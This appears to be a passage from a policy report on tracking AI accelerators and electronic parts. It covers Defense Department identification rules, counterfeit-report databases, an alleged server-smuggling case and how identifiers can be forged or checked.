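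The marks used ink from Applied DNA Sciences containing plant-derived DNA, with a different sequence for each supplier. An inspector could check for the ink with a special light, then send a swab to a laboratory to identify the supplier. Copying the sequence would be much harder than copying a printed label.

Suppliers objected to the cost and to their dependence on a single company. The agency at first reimbursed them for the marking, then after about two years began doing it at its own test laboratory. The marks did not become a general requirement for defence contractors, and neither of the current DFARS clauses mentions them.

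Another difficulty, besides cost, was that a DNA mark identifies the company that applied it, which may be a distributor rather than the chip's manufacturer. If a distributor unknowingly bought and marked fakes, the laboratory would correctly trace the ink to that distributor even though the chips were fake. The mark helped identify who had sold a bad part, but it could not distinguish between chips in the same supplier's stock, which an ordinary serial number does at almost no cost.

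## What do government registers and counterfeit-report databases hold?

The US Defense Department's Item Unique Identification (IUID) Registry is probably the closest thing any government has to a chip registry. It has entries for tens of millions of individual pieces of hardware that the department has bought or that its contractors hold for it. The department and its suppliers also share warnings about suspect parts through GIDEP, and a private company, ERAI, keeps a similar database for the wider electronics trade.

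### How a supplier builds the identifier

Each item in the registry has a unique item identifier, or UII. DFARS's *Item Unique Identification and Valuation* (2023), contract clause 252.211-7003, gives suppliers two ways to build one. The simpler way joins an issuing agency code, an enterprise identifier and a serial number. The enterprise identifier is the supplier's own code, and the issuing agency is the organisation that assigned it. With this method, the supplier must never reuse a serial number on any of its products. The other way adds the part, lot or batch number before the serial number, which must be unique only within that part, lot or batch. A supplier can also use a commercial number that the department recognises, such as a vehicle identification number.

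MilPac, a software vendor, gives D1HDL9KTX252A0001 as a sample identifier. The D stands for the system of five-character company codes that the US government and NATO use, and 1HDL9 is the company's code. The other eleven characters could be a serial number, or a part number followed by a serial number. Even a reader who knew the string contained both could not tell where the part number ends, because part KTX252 with serial A0001 produces the same string as part KTX252A with serial 0001.

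The clause forbids a supplier from using the same UII for two items. Each item carries a data matrix, a small square barcode with separators between its fields. A database that stored only the fields joined into one string would lose the separators, so a chip registry would do better to store each field separately.

The Department of Defense simplified the scheme in November 2024. Its *DoD Serially Managed Items of Tangible Personal Property and Item Unique Identification* (2024) sets out a single format that combines the manufacturer's company code, original part number and serial number. These stay the same for the item's life, even if somebody rebuilds it. If any of them is unknown, the item's owner can substitute its own company code or a number that it assigns. The company code in a UII may therefore belong to whoever owned the item when it was marked, not to the manufacturer. Items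 with older UIIs can keep them.

### Which purchases need a UII

A supplier must provide a UII for any delivered item that costs the government $5,000 or more per unit, unless the contract exempts it. Cheaper items and parts inside a delivered item need one if the contract lists them. Suppliers must pass the clause on to subcontractors that provide such items, including those that sell ordinary commercial products.

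The 2026 text is less clear about the $5,000 threshold. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* on Part 11 of the purchasing rules took effect on 1 February 2026, alongside the one on quality rules. Its instructions to contracting officers require unique identification for "all delivered items". The corresponding instructions in the regulation it replaces, which CustomsMobile reproduces, included the threshold. However, the deviation also reprints the contract clause, which still has the threshold.

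The policy therefore calls for a UII on a $40 cable, but the clause does not. A supplier's duty comes from the contract, so the $5,000 threshold probably still applies in practice. Contracting officers who want to follow the broader policy can list cheaper items in the contract.

### What the registry records at delivery

The supplier reports the UII and its component codes, the item's cost, the unit of measure, and whether the item has a warranty. It submits this data in the receiving report, the electronic form the government uses to accept a delivery. In 2014 the department planned to make its software reject receiving reports that lacked the identification data, according to the web page for GAO's audit *Defense Logistics* (2012), which lists the department's later responses.

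For a part inside a larger assembly, the supplier also reports the UII of that assembly, called the "parent". This is the same kind of link as in a manufacturer's genealogy records, but the government holds it.

According to the 2024 instruction, the registry contains data on the first assignment of each UII and the purchase value of new items. The required fields do not include the item's location or the unit that will use it. Military bases and depots track their equipment in separate property systems.

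The scheme deliberately excludes some property. Intelligence agencies keep their own records of classified or sensitive equipment. The scheme also leaves out equipment sold to foreign militaries if it will not enter US stocks and the department will not support it after the sale. A chip registry that followed this example would miss some exports, and exports are the transfers that export-control officials most want to see.

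### Would an accelerator get its own entry?

Suppose the department buys 20 accelerator boards as spares for $25,000 each. Each board is a delivered item above the threshold, so each needs its own UII. The maker's serial number and part number could supply two of the UII's three parts.

If the department buys 100 servers at $300,000 each, with eight accelerators in each, the delivered items are the servers, because under the clause a unit made of many components is a single item. The price of a board inside a server does not trigger the rule, and under the 2026 policy contracts may not state the value of embedded parts separately.

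| Purchase | UIIs for servers | UIIs for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 spare boards | 0 | 20 |
| 100 servers, no embedded parts listed | 100 | 0 |
| 100 servers, accelerators listed in the contract | 100 | 800 |
| Computing time from a commercial cloud | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the department would own 800 accelerators, but its registry would not list any of them separately. An official could work out the number from the servers' specifications, but could not identify an accelerator that somebody had removed and sold.

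The department could avoid this by putting the accelerators on the contract's list. AFARS's *Contract clauses*, part of the Army's purchasing rules, requires the contract to include an attachment listing any embedded parts that are "serially managed", meaning the department has decided to track them individually. The office that manages a type of item makes that decision. The 2024 instruction lets it choose items that are prone to counterfeiting or a target for cyber attacks, or any others for which it can make a business case, so accelerators could plausibly qualify.

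Listing the accelerators would solve only part of the problem, because the supplier reports each board's parent server at delivery and the instruction does not require the military base to update it. If a technician at the base later moved a board from server 14 to server 62, the registry would still list server 14 as the parent.

### How custody changes are meant to work

Custody rules are stricter when a contractor holds government property, such as a radar it is repairing or test equipment on loan. If the contract contains the relevant clause, the contractor must report changes in an item's custody, identification or disposition in the Government-Furnished Property (GFP) Module, part of the department's online purchasing system.

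DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Efforts to Remediate Financial Statement Material Weaknesses* (2025) describes how a transfer to a contractor should work:

1. The military service ships the item, and its property system notifies the contractor that the item is in transit.
2. The contractor receives the item and confirms this in the GFP Module.
3. The module sends the confirmation to the service's property system.
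4. The service's system closes the shipment and shows the item in the contractor's custody.

This design would also suit a chip registry, because both the seller and the buyer have to report each transfer. If a seller reported shipping 50 accelerators and the buyer confirmed only 48, the registry would immediately show that two were missing.

The auditors found that the third step does not work as planned, because the Army, Navy and Air Force had not connected their property systems directly to the module. Senior officials had suggested that the services use the module but had not ordered them to. The department first reported its accounts of property held by contractors as a serious weakness in fiscal 2001. It postponed the target date for fixing them seven times between 2003 and 2020, most recently to fiscal 2026.

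In 2014 the US Department of Defense estimated that contractors held at least $220 billion of its property, which government auditors considered much too low. It has not produced a new department-wide estimate since. The audit was about financial statements, so it does not give an error rate for the IUID Registry. But it covers the same kind of transfers that a chip registry would have to follow, in a case where the department owns the property, writes the rules and pays the contractors who hold it.

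### How complete is the registry?

The fullest public audit of the identification scheme is from 2012. According to GAO, by January of that year more than 2,500 contractors had registered over 11.5 million new items and pieces of government property in their possession. The services had also begun to mark "legacy" items, meaning equipment they already owned, but nobody knew how many there were.

| | Legacy items that qualified (millions) | Marked by late 2011 (millions) |
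|---|---|---|
| Navy | 60.6 | No figure |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 30.0 | None |
| Army | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Air Force | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Marine Corps | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 122.0 | 2.7 |

By this count, the department had marked about 2% of the legacy items that qualified. A departmental task force had put the total at about 60 million, roughly half the services' figure. Even the services' figure was incomplete, because the Navy had left out parts inside other equipment, such as a circuit board in an aircraft. The same approach would have missed accelerators inside servers.

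The registry also had 4.9 million legacy items, 2.2 million more than the services said they had marked. It included 1.6 million "virtual" UIIs, numbers that officials had assigned to items before marking them. These may explain part of the gap, but that would still leave about 600,000 entries unexplained. Virtual UIIs saved technicians from taking equipment apart just to label a component, but an inspector could not match one to an object by reading the object's label. The 2024 instruction no longer allows them.

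The Marine Corps and the Air Force both reported that more than 10% of the barcodes they had checked on new items were deficient. Some were unreadable or had missing or badly arranged data, and others contained a UII that nobody had registered. The department's contract inspectors relied on suppliers for barcode scanners and could not check the codes electronically if a supplier had none.

By early 2017 the registry had more than 32.7 million items, according to A2B Tracking, a company that sells asset-tracking products. This is about twice the 2012 total for new and legacy items combined. The company compares its figure with the 122 million items in the audit, but the audit figure covered only legacy equipment and the registry also includes new purchases, so the comparison doesn't show what share of the department's property is registered.

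The department acted on five of the audit's nine recommendations, including better checks on suppliers' barcodes and numerical goals for marking old equipment. It did not carry out the three on sharing UII data between the services' computer systems. Officials told the auditors in 2018 that the programme's aims had changed and that two of the three no longer applied. The third was for the Navy to plan how to share its data, and the auditors closed it in 2021 because the Navy had not acted.

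The audit also casts doubt on the expected savings. The task force had predicted that tracking individual items would save 4% to 6% of a maintenance budget of about $83 billion, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. It took those percentages from case studies of five programmes, none of which used UIIs. A chip registry would need a better justification than maintenance savings, especially if private companies had to pay for it.

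### GIDEP, a shared list of warnings

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) grew out of a 1959 scheme in which US missile programmes shared test results to avoid repeating each other's work. Members now use it to exchange warnings about defective, discontinued and suspect counterfeit parts. Membership is free and open only to US and Canadian government agencies and their suppliers.

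A defence contractor covered by the anti-counterfeiting rules must report to GIDEP within 60 days if it finds a counterfeit electronic part or has reason to suspect one. In 2019 regulators added a clause to the general federal purchasing rules that extended this duty to other agencies' contracts for critical or high-quality items, and to serious defects in parts with more than one use. The clause did not cover purchases under the rules for commercial products, so a company that sold standard AI servers to an agency would generally have had no duty to report under it.

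A typical report on a suspect part lists the part number, the manufacturer's name on the package, the lot or date code, the company that sold the part, and the test findings. The reporting company normally contacts the supplier first, and GIDEP can publish the supplier's reply with the report. Congress protected contractors from civil lawsuits over required reports if they made a reasonable effort to establish that the part was counterfeit. Without this protection, a company that named a seller based on one laboratory test would take a considerable legal risk.

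In *Counterfeit Parts* (GAO-16-236, 2016), GAO counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in the system from fiscal 2011 to 2015, or about 105 a year. Contractors submitted most of them. The Defense Department was not checking whether its own agencies reported the fakes they found, and it had no standard for how much evidence an agency needed before reporting. An agency that waited for conclusive tests could leave other buyers unaware of the problem for months.

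GAO's third criticism was that the department had no guidance on when agencies should restrict a report to government readers. A restriction can protect a criminal investigation, but it also keeps the warning from contractors that may have the same parts in stock.

### ERAI's commercial database

ERAI is a US company that collects reports of suspect parts and problem suppliers from distributors, manufacturers and test laboratories. Subscribers pay to search the database, usually before they buy from an unfamiliar seller. The database covers much of the commercial market outside government contracts, but companies are not legally required to report to ERAI.

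Its yearly totals have ranged from roughly 500 to 1,000 reported parts in recent years, with about 1,000 in 2024. These totals include both suspected counterfeits and parts that failed to meet their specifications. A report can cover a single chip or a reel of several thousand, so the totals are not counts of physical chips.

### Why reports do not measure counterfeiting

A fake part gets into these databases only if somebody buys it, notices that something is wrong and decides to report it. A change at any of these steps can change the total. In an invented example, buyers receive 10,000 lots of parts in each of two years:

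| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit lots | 200 | 100 |
| Share that buyers detect | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detected lots that they report | 30% | 75% |
| Reports | 30 | 60 |

The number of reports doubled even though the number of counterfeit lots halved, so an official who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that counterfeiting had increased. Nobody can calculate a counterfeiting rate from the databases either, because several buyers may report the same lot and the databases do not record how many genuine parts the industry bought.

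Agencies and contractors told GAO that attention from Congress had increased reporting in 2011 and 2012, and that better purchasing partly explained the later fall in reporting. The Senate inquiry found about 1,800 cases, or roughly 900 a year, while GIDEP later averaged 105 a year. The two counts cover different years and may define a case differently, but the gap suggests that many suspected fakes never reached GIDEP.

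### Items owned and parts suspected

A buyer who searches GIDEP for a part and finds no warning learns very little, because the part may be a fake that nobody has reported. In a complete registry of owned items, a missing entry would be evidence of a problem. The Defense Department's registry is not complete enough for that, and an unregistered circuit board may simply be old or have arrived inside a larger machine.

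The difference affects which registry functions each system can perform:

| Function | Item registry | GIDEP and ERAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier for each unit | Yes, for items that qualify | Usually no; reports mostly use part numbers and lot or date codes |
| Complete production list | No; it covers only the department's own property | No |
| Links between die, package, board and server | Only where the contract requires them | No |
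| Authentication | No; the barcode only identifies the item | No, though reports can help a buyer spot a similar fake |
| Current owner and place | Partly, through the GFP Module while a contractor holds the item | No |
| Access for an overseeing body | Yes, for the department | GIDEP is open to member agencies; ERAI charges for access |
| Legal duty to report changes | Contractors only, under their contracts | No; GIDEP's duty covers suspect parts, not changes of holder |

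Neither GIDEP nor ERAI would normally list a smuggled accelerator, since the part is genuine. Officials could issue similar shared warnings, but they would need identifiers for individual boards. Suppose smugglers diverted 300 boards from a production run of 20,000. A warning based on the part number and date code would also cast suspicion on the 19,700 boards with lawful owners. A list of the 300 serial numbers, much like the list of stolen chip IDs that C.J. Clark proposed, would avoid this.

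## Can an identifier be copied, altered or moved to another product?

A list of 300 diverted serial numbers helps only if the number on each board belongs to that board. Someone can move a sticker to another board in minutes, or print a false marking on a package. A dealer can also sell a used chip under its true number and lie about its history. With more skill, a counterfeiter can build a chip that reports another chip's number, or try to change the number inside a genuine die.

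### Stickers on dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia accelerators to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth were sent there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If a server with eight accelerators cost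 $300,000, those shipments would have contained about 1,700 servers and 13,600 accelerators.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its servers.

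For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Some of the dummies were in a warehouse again when the Commerce Department inspected the buyer's purchases in December. Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

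An inspector who compared those stickers with Super Micro's sales records would have found the right numbers at the right address. Even if the records were accurate and the stickers genuine, the check would still fail, because the stickers are only glued on and can be moved to another machine. The prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection but do not claim that it worked. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that the inspector never saw the real servers, which had already gone to China.

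Switching on a dummy would have exposed it at once, and opening the case to look for the accelerators probably would have too. Both checks are inconvenient in a warehouse full of boxes, partly because an AI server needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket supplies. But an inspector could choose a few boxes and have them connected in a proper rack.

### The state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw and Chang did, so their part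 in the scheme remains alleged.

Liaw's trial is due in March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's independent directors said their investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. A 2024 board review of 11 export transactions had also found no sign that anyone at the company knew of any diversion. Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling was already under way at the time.

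If the indictment in the Supermicro case is right, the staff who stopped the shipments had good reason to be suspicious, but they faced a senior executive who wanted the sales to go ahead and an audit method that relied on what the buyer chose to show them. It is therefore a little unfair to them for David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, to say in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, that the company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. A registry that took its information from the same company would have received the same false reports.

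### Genuine boards with false labels

Smugglers can also remove a genuine label to disguise a restricted product. In a sworn statement from December 2025, a Commerce Department agent describes a group that allegedly did this in US warehouses. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) accuses Fanyue Gong, who owns a Brooklyn technology company, of hiring people to replace the Nvidia labels on accelerators with ones reading "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company.

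The export papers allegedly described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". An officer who compared the boxes with the papers might have found nothing wrong, because the false labels were consistent with the false papers. The logistics firm that stored the goods usually received only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. In May 2025 agents received information about a shipment in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later agents, including one undercover, went there and saw people changing the labels.

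One worker told agents that he had relabelled goods for Gong four or five times. The complaint only has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

A new sticker should not change the serial number, UUID or certified key stored electronically in a working Nvidia accelerator. An officer could therefore have identified one of the boards by powering it up, and traced its first buyer with Nvidia's sales records, but would have learned nothing useful from scanning barcodes alone.

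### Remarked packages and used parts

If the maker stored a chip's grade in the die, a buyer can catch a remarked chip by comparing that grade with the printing on the package. For example, if the package is marked for use at up to 125°C but the stored grade is 70°C, the printing is wrong.

If a chip has no stored grade, the buyer has to look for traces of the old marking or test it at high temperature. A chip that fails at 125°C clearly does not meet the grade marked on its package. Passing is weaker evidence, because some ordinary chips will work for a while outside their rated range, and the test may last an hour while the equipment has to last twenty years.

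A registry that used die IDs would still track an accelerator whose package had been re-marked. But if officials took the model name from the package, a counterfeiter could make a restricted product look like an unrestricted one, so the registry should get the model name from the maker's entry for that die ID.

Used parts sold as new are a different problem, because the identifier is usually genuine. It shows which chip this is, but not how long it has been used. The maker's records can help. If they show that the chip went to a server builder in 2019, a buyer has reason to doubt a dealer who offers it as new in 2026. Electrical tests for ageing can add evidence, though a chip used for only a few weeks may be hard to distinguish from a new one.

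A lawful second-hand sale does not threaten a registry as long as somebody reports it. If a used accelerator turns up at a new site with its original number, officials can trace it to its previous holder. The registry should permanently keep the numbers of chips that companies report as scrapped, marked as such, so that an official would notice if one came back into use.

### A valid number in the wrong chip

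An ECID is hard to rewrite because nobody can restore a broken fuse. But this doesn't stop a counterfeiter from reading the number and putting it into a different chip. The copy will have the right length and layout, and it will match an entry in the manufacturer's list.

The manufacturer could digitally sign each ECID with a secret key so that buyers could verify that the manufacturer had issued it. A counterfeiter could then no longer invent new numbers, but could still copy a genuine number together with its signature.

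A registry can sometimes find a copy by looking for duplicates. Whether this works depends on what happened to the original:

| Original chip | Chip with the copied number | What the registry would show |
|---|---|---|
| In a registered data centre | In another registered data centre | The same number in two places |
| Scrapped, and reported as scrapped | In a registered data centre | A scrapped chip in use |
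| Smuggled abroad | In the data centre that should hold the original | One chip, in the expected place |

A search for duplicates fails when chips are smuggled, because the smuggler's customer has no reason to register the original and only the copy ever appears. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly served the same purpose as such a copy, with stickers instead of electronic numbers.

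Few organisations could build a working clone of a modern AI accelerator, because they would need both the design and an advanced foundry. An operator who wanted to deceive an inspector would more likely use cheaper hardware or alter the software that reports the identifiers. An inspector could counter this by timing a demanding calculation. If the declared model should finish in ten minutes and the board takes fifty, the board is probably not that model, even if its identifier is valid. The test cannot distinguish between units of the same model, so a second genuine accelerator of that model would also pass.

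### Changing a number stored in fuses

Altering the ID in a genuine die is harder, partly because a fuse link, once broken, cannot be restored. Suppose an intact link reads as 0 and a broken one as 1. Wafer number 12 is then 001100 in six bits. Someone able to break more links could turn any of the four zeros into ones and produce 15 other numbers, including 13 (001101) and 28 (011100). They could not produce 11 (001011), because that would mean restoring a link the factory had broken.

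The new number also has to pass a check against the registry. A die whose number has been changed to show wafer 13 will probably have the same number as the real die at that position on wafer 13. If the real die is in the registry, the two entries will conflict. If the maker scrapped it, the number should not be in use.

Designers can make such changes easy to detect. One way is to store each bit with its opposite, writing a 1 as 10 and a 0 as 01, so that exactly one fuse in each pair is broken. Breaking the other fuse gives 11, which is invalid and shows anyone reading the memory that it has been altered. This doubles the number of fuses, but a 64-bit number still needs only 128. A lock that blocks further writing adds protection, at least against someone who uses the chip's normal programming circuits.

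Destroying an ID is easier than forging one. A person who broke every remaining link would turn the ID into a string of ones. An inspector would know that something was wrong but couldn't tell which chip it was. A registry would need a rule for accelerators with unreadable IDs. It could treat them as undeclared until the holder or manufacturer established their identity by other means, such as the board's serial number and repair records.

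### Proving that a chip holds a secret key

A secret key makes copying much harder because the chip can calculate with the key but has no command to output it. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip returns an answer that depends on both the number and the key, as in the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

In a simplified example, on Monday the inspector sends 4471 and the chip returns 9028. A counterfeiter records both numbers. On Tuesday the inspector sends 1163, for which the correct response is 3350, but the counterfeiter has only 9028. Real systems use numbers so long that a counterfeiter could not realistically guess the response, and the inspector is very unlikely to send the same number twice.

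The inspector must also be able to verify the answer without learning the secret. In Nvidia's system, the chip signs its answer with a private key, and a certificate from Nvidia contains the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one. The certificate is as easy to copy as an ECID, but a chip without the private key can't produce signatures that match it.

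This protection depends on the key staying secret. A well-equipped laboratory might extract a key from a chip, and a counterfeiter could then copy it into many others. Each chip would pass when checked individually, so the registry would still have to look for duplicates. Someone who stole the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could do more damage by certifying chips the manufacturer never made.

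A correct answer also does not show where the chip is. The answer could come over a network from a genuine accelerator in another building, so an inspector has to make sure that the machine in the room is producing it without outside help. A smuggled accelerator would pass the test anywhere, because its key still works. A physical fingerprint drawn from random differences in the silicon can replace a stored key if somebody recorded the fingerprint while the chip was new.

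### What the test standards cover

Most electronic parts have no secret key, so buyers depend on inspection. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes three standards on how to do it. AS5553, first issued in 2009, is for companies that buy parts and build them into equipment. It covers purchasing, verification, and the control and reporting of suspect parts. AS6081, issued in 2012, sets similar requirements for distributors, including independent ones that sell parts without the manufacturer's authorisation.

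AS6171, from 2016, is for test laboratories. It has a general part on assessing risk and choosing tests, and separate documents for individual techniques, including visual inspection, X-rays, chemical analysis, ultrasound, electrical tests, and opening the package to examine the die.

These techniques work best when the laboratory has a part it knows is authentic, or good data from the manufacturer. For a chip that went out of production decades ago, the laboratory may have neither. Some tests also destroy the part, so a laboratory can use them only on a sample.

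There are few reliable figures on how many fakes these tests miss. Measuring a miss rate requires giving laboratories a mixture of real and fake parts without telling them which are which. Research papers usually evaluate one technique on a few types of chip under controlled conditions, and the results may not apply to a crate of mixed parts from a broker.

GAO's undercover purchases give a little evidence that laboratory testing can detect fakes. The laboratory caught all five parts with date codes later than the end of production, but a method that missed 45% of fakes would still catch all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The impossible date codes were also a strong clue that a careful counterfeiter would avoid.

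None of these tests can detect diversion, but a laboratory could have exposed the dummy servers in minutes if anybody had sent it one.

### DARPA's SHIELD programme

In 2014 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to give ordinary chips the protection of a secret key without redesigning them. The programme was called SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense). DARPA wanted a separate piece of silicon, called a dielet, that would measure about a tenth of a millimetre on each side and cost less than a cent. A manufacturer could put one inside the package of a new chip, or a trusted party could attach one to an existing chip.

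The dielet would have no electrical connection to the chip it protected. An inspector would hold a small probe close to the package to power the dielet and read its serial number. A server would then send a random challenge, which the dielet would encrypt with its secret key and return along with data from sensors designed to record tampering. DARPA also wanted the dielet to be so fragile that trying to move it to another package would destroy it.

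This design would have solved several problems with existing identifiers. An inspector could have checked a chip that was switched off, including a simple one with no memory. A copied serial number would have failed the challenge. But because the dielet was separate from the main chip, a correct answer would have proved only that the dielet was genuine. As with the DNA marks, the buyer would still have had to trust that the dielet was attached to the right chip.

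DARPA paid Northrop Grumman and other contractors to develop the technology. Chipmakers do not appear to have adopted it for general production, and neither of the current DFARS clauses on counterfeit parts requires it. Besides getting the price below a cent, somebody would have had to attach the dielets during packaging, keep the keys safe and run the server for as long as the parts stayed in use, which for military equipment can mean decades.

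An AI accelerator has less need for a dielet because it is expensive enough to justify building a key into its own silicon. SHIELD's most useful idea for a registry is probably checking parts without powering them on, which would suit inspections of boxes in a warehouse or at a border.

### How many units should an inspector check?

Nobody can power up and authenticate every accelerator in a large fleet by hand, so inspectors would have to sample. If 5% of the units at a company's sites were fake, inspectors would need 59 random checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding one. Each check would have a 95% chance of landing on a genuine unit, so the chance of all 59 doing so would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

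This calculation works for any large fleet, whether it has 10,000 units or a million. A small group needs fewer checks, because each genuine unit the inspector sets aside makes the next one more likely to be fake. In a room with 100 units and five fakes, 45 checks are enough.

The number of checks rises quickly when fakes are rare or the test is unreliable:

| Share of units that are fake | Checks needed if the test catches every fake | Checks needed if it catches half |
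|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Each figure gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. An inspector who makes 59 good checks and finds no fakes can therefore reasonably conclude that fewer than 5% of the units are fake. In a fleet of 100,000, a few thousand accelerators could still be missing.

No number of checks will help if the test cannot detect the fakes. An inspector who read the stickers on 59 of the dummy servers, or on all of them, would have found only valid numbers. If the whole group consisted of dummies, an inspector who tried to start just one server would have found a fake.

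The inspector must also choose which units to test. In the L-3 case from the Senate inquiry, the supplier picked the 18 memory chips that passed the test, then sold thousands of fakes. If even 5% of a shipment is fake, a random sample of 18 chips has a 60% chance of including at least one. A clean sample from a shipment with so many fakes therefore suggests that the supplier chose the chips carefully or that the test was poor.

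Fakes may also be concentrated in one place. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators spread evenly over 20 sites, and all 500 fakes are at one of them. If an inspector picks one site at random and makes all 59 checks there, the chance of finding a fake is only about 5%. If the inspector draws 59 units at random from the whole fleet, the chance goes back up to 95%, but the inspector will have to visit about 19 of the 20 sites unless the accelerators can be authenticated remotely. The company should not learn which units have been drawn until the check begins, or it will have time to prepare them.

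## How do companies share provenance records with one another?

Authentication can show which accelerator is in a rack, but not how it got there. To trace its path, an inspector needs records from the companies that handled it, but they can usually keep those records private. Several groups have designed ways for companies to share enough of their records to support a product's history without opening their whole databases.

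### Why companies hold records back

*Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that some manufacturers and suppliers limit access to their data to protect their designs and competitive position. Some put the data behind a paywall or share it selectively. Production and shipping records can also reveal a company's methods and suppliers.

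If a distributor buys an accelerator for $20,000 and sells it for $25,000, a customer who can trace the board to the distributor's source might buy there next time.

Companies can still share records privately, with a buyer asking its supplier, which asks its own supplier, and so on back to the factory. This is slow, and it fails if any company along the way has closed, lost its files or won't answer. If six companies handled each chip and each could produce 90% of its records, the full history would be available for only about 53% of chips (0.9⁶), assuming the gaps at different companies were unrelated.

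### NIST's linked records

NIST first looked at blockchains in *Blockchain and Related Technologies to Support Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability* (2022), by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues. A blockchain is a ledger that many members keep matching copies of, so one member can't quietly change an old entry. The report's case studies included a proof of concept in aviation, a supply process for the Defense Department and a production line at a Fortune 500 company, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Highlights Potential Use of Blockchain Tech in Product Traceability*. NIST then planned a test system in which each industry would write its records to its own ledger, according to Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE project delivers manufacturing supply chain traceability using blockchain-related technologies*.

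The framework that followed doesn't require a blockchain. In the 2025 draft, each industry group can choose its own storage technology and rules, as long as its records follow a common structure. NIST published the final version in September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, presents the framework as a way to build a product's history without a central repository, while each company protects the information it considers sensitive.

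The draft sets out the technical design. Each record describes one event: a company makes an item, assembles it from other items, ships it, receives it or puts it into operation. Here is an invented record for the first shipment of B-04, the accelerator that reached an Oslo data centre through Distributor L:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record ID | R-201 |
| Type of event | Ship |
| Time of the event | 3 February, 14:30 |
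| Time of the entry | 3 February, 14:35 |
| Organisation and site | Accelerator maker, warehouse 2 |
| Tracked item | Shipment S-9 |
| Link to an earlier record | R-200, in which the maker recorded making B-04 |
| Event data | Carrier, tracking number, expected arrival |
| Supplemental link | Customs declaration |

An auditor can compare the time an event happened with the time it was recorded. If a data centre records a February delivery in September, the day before an inspection, the auditor has reason to ask why. The supplemental link is optional, and the linked document may sit in a private system that the auditor can't open.

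### How the links reveal a change

A link contains the web address of a repository, the details needed to find one record there, and a hash of that record. The draft's examples use a type of hash that is 64 hexadecimal digits long. Changing any character in the record would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can realistically construct a different record with the same one. With the hashes shortened to four digits, the start of B-04's history might look like this:

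| Record | Company | Hash of the earlier record | The record's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-200, make | Accelerator maker | None | 7c1e |
| R-201, ship | Accelerator maker | 7c1e | 93ab |
| R-310, receive | Distributor L | 93ab | 5d40 |

Suppose the maker later changes R-200 to show a different chip, which changes the record's hash to 04d2. Anyone who follows the link from R-201 will notice that 04d2 doesn't match 7c1e. The maker could put the new hash into R-201, but then R-201's hash would change too and no longer match the 93ab in Distributor L's record. The maker would need L's help to hide the change.

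The newest record in a chain has less protection because no other company has stored its hash yet. If Distributor L ran its own repository, it could rewrite R-310 until the next buyer linked to L's records. Before then, only the repository's rules or a copy saved by someone else could prevent or expose the change.

Hashes can also raise false alarms. The same data in a different order produces a different hash, so a software upgrade that rearranged the fields could make thousands of genuine records look tampered with. The draft therefore recommends that repositories either keep each record exactly as the company submitted it or use an encoding with fixed rules for order and spacing.

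A hash protects data without disclosing it, so a foundry could publish a hash of its production list and keep the list private.

### Who can read the records

The draft allows a buyer to retrieve a record without an account at the company that wrote the record. The buyer needs the record's ID and an "access hash", a code calculated from some of the record's fields, such as its two timestamps. The supplier passes on a link that contains both. In the draft's example, an operator of critical infrastructure follows links from a machine to its manufacturer and then to the maker of a chip inside the machine, querying a separate repository for each.

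A competitor without the link would have to guess a long ID and its access hash. Repositories are also supposed to limit the rate of requests so that nobody can download the records by trying millions of combinations. But a buyer could presumably share the link with somebody else, who could then see the records too. A company that wants tighter control can add further restrictions.

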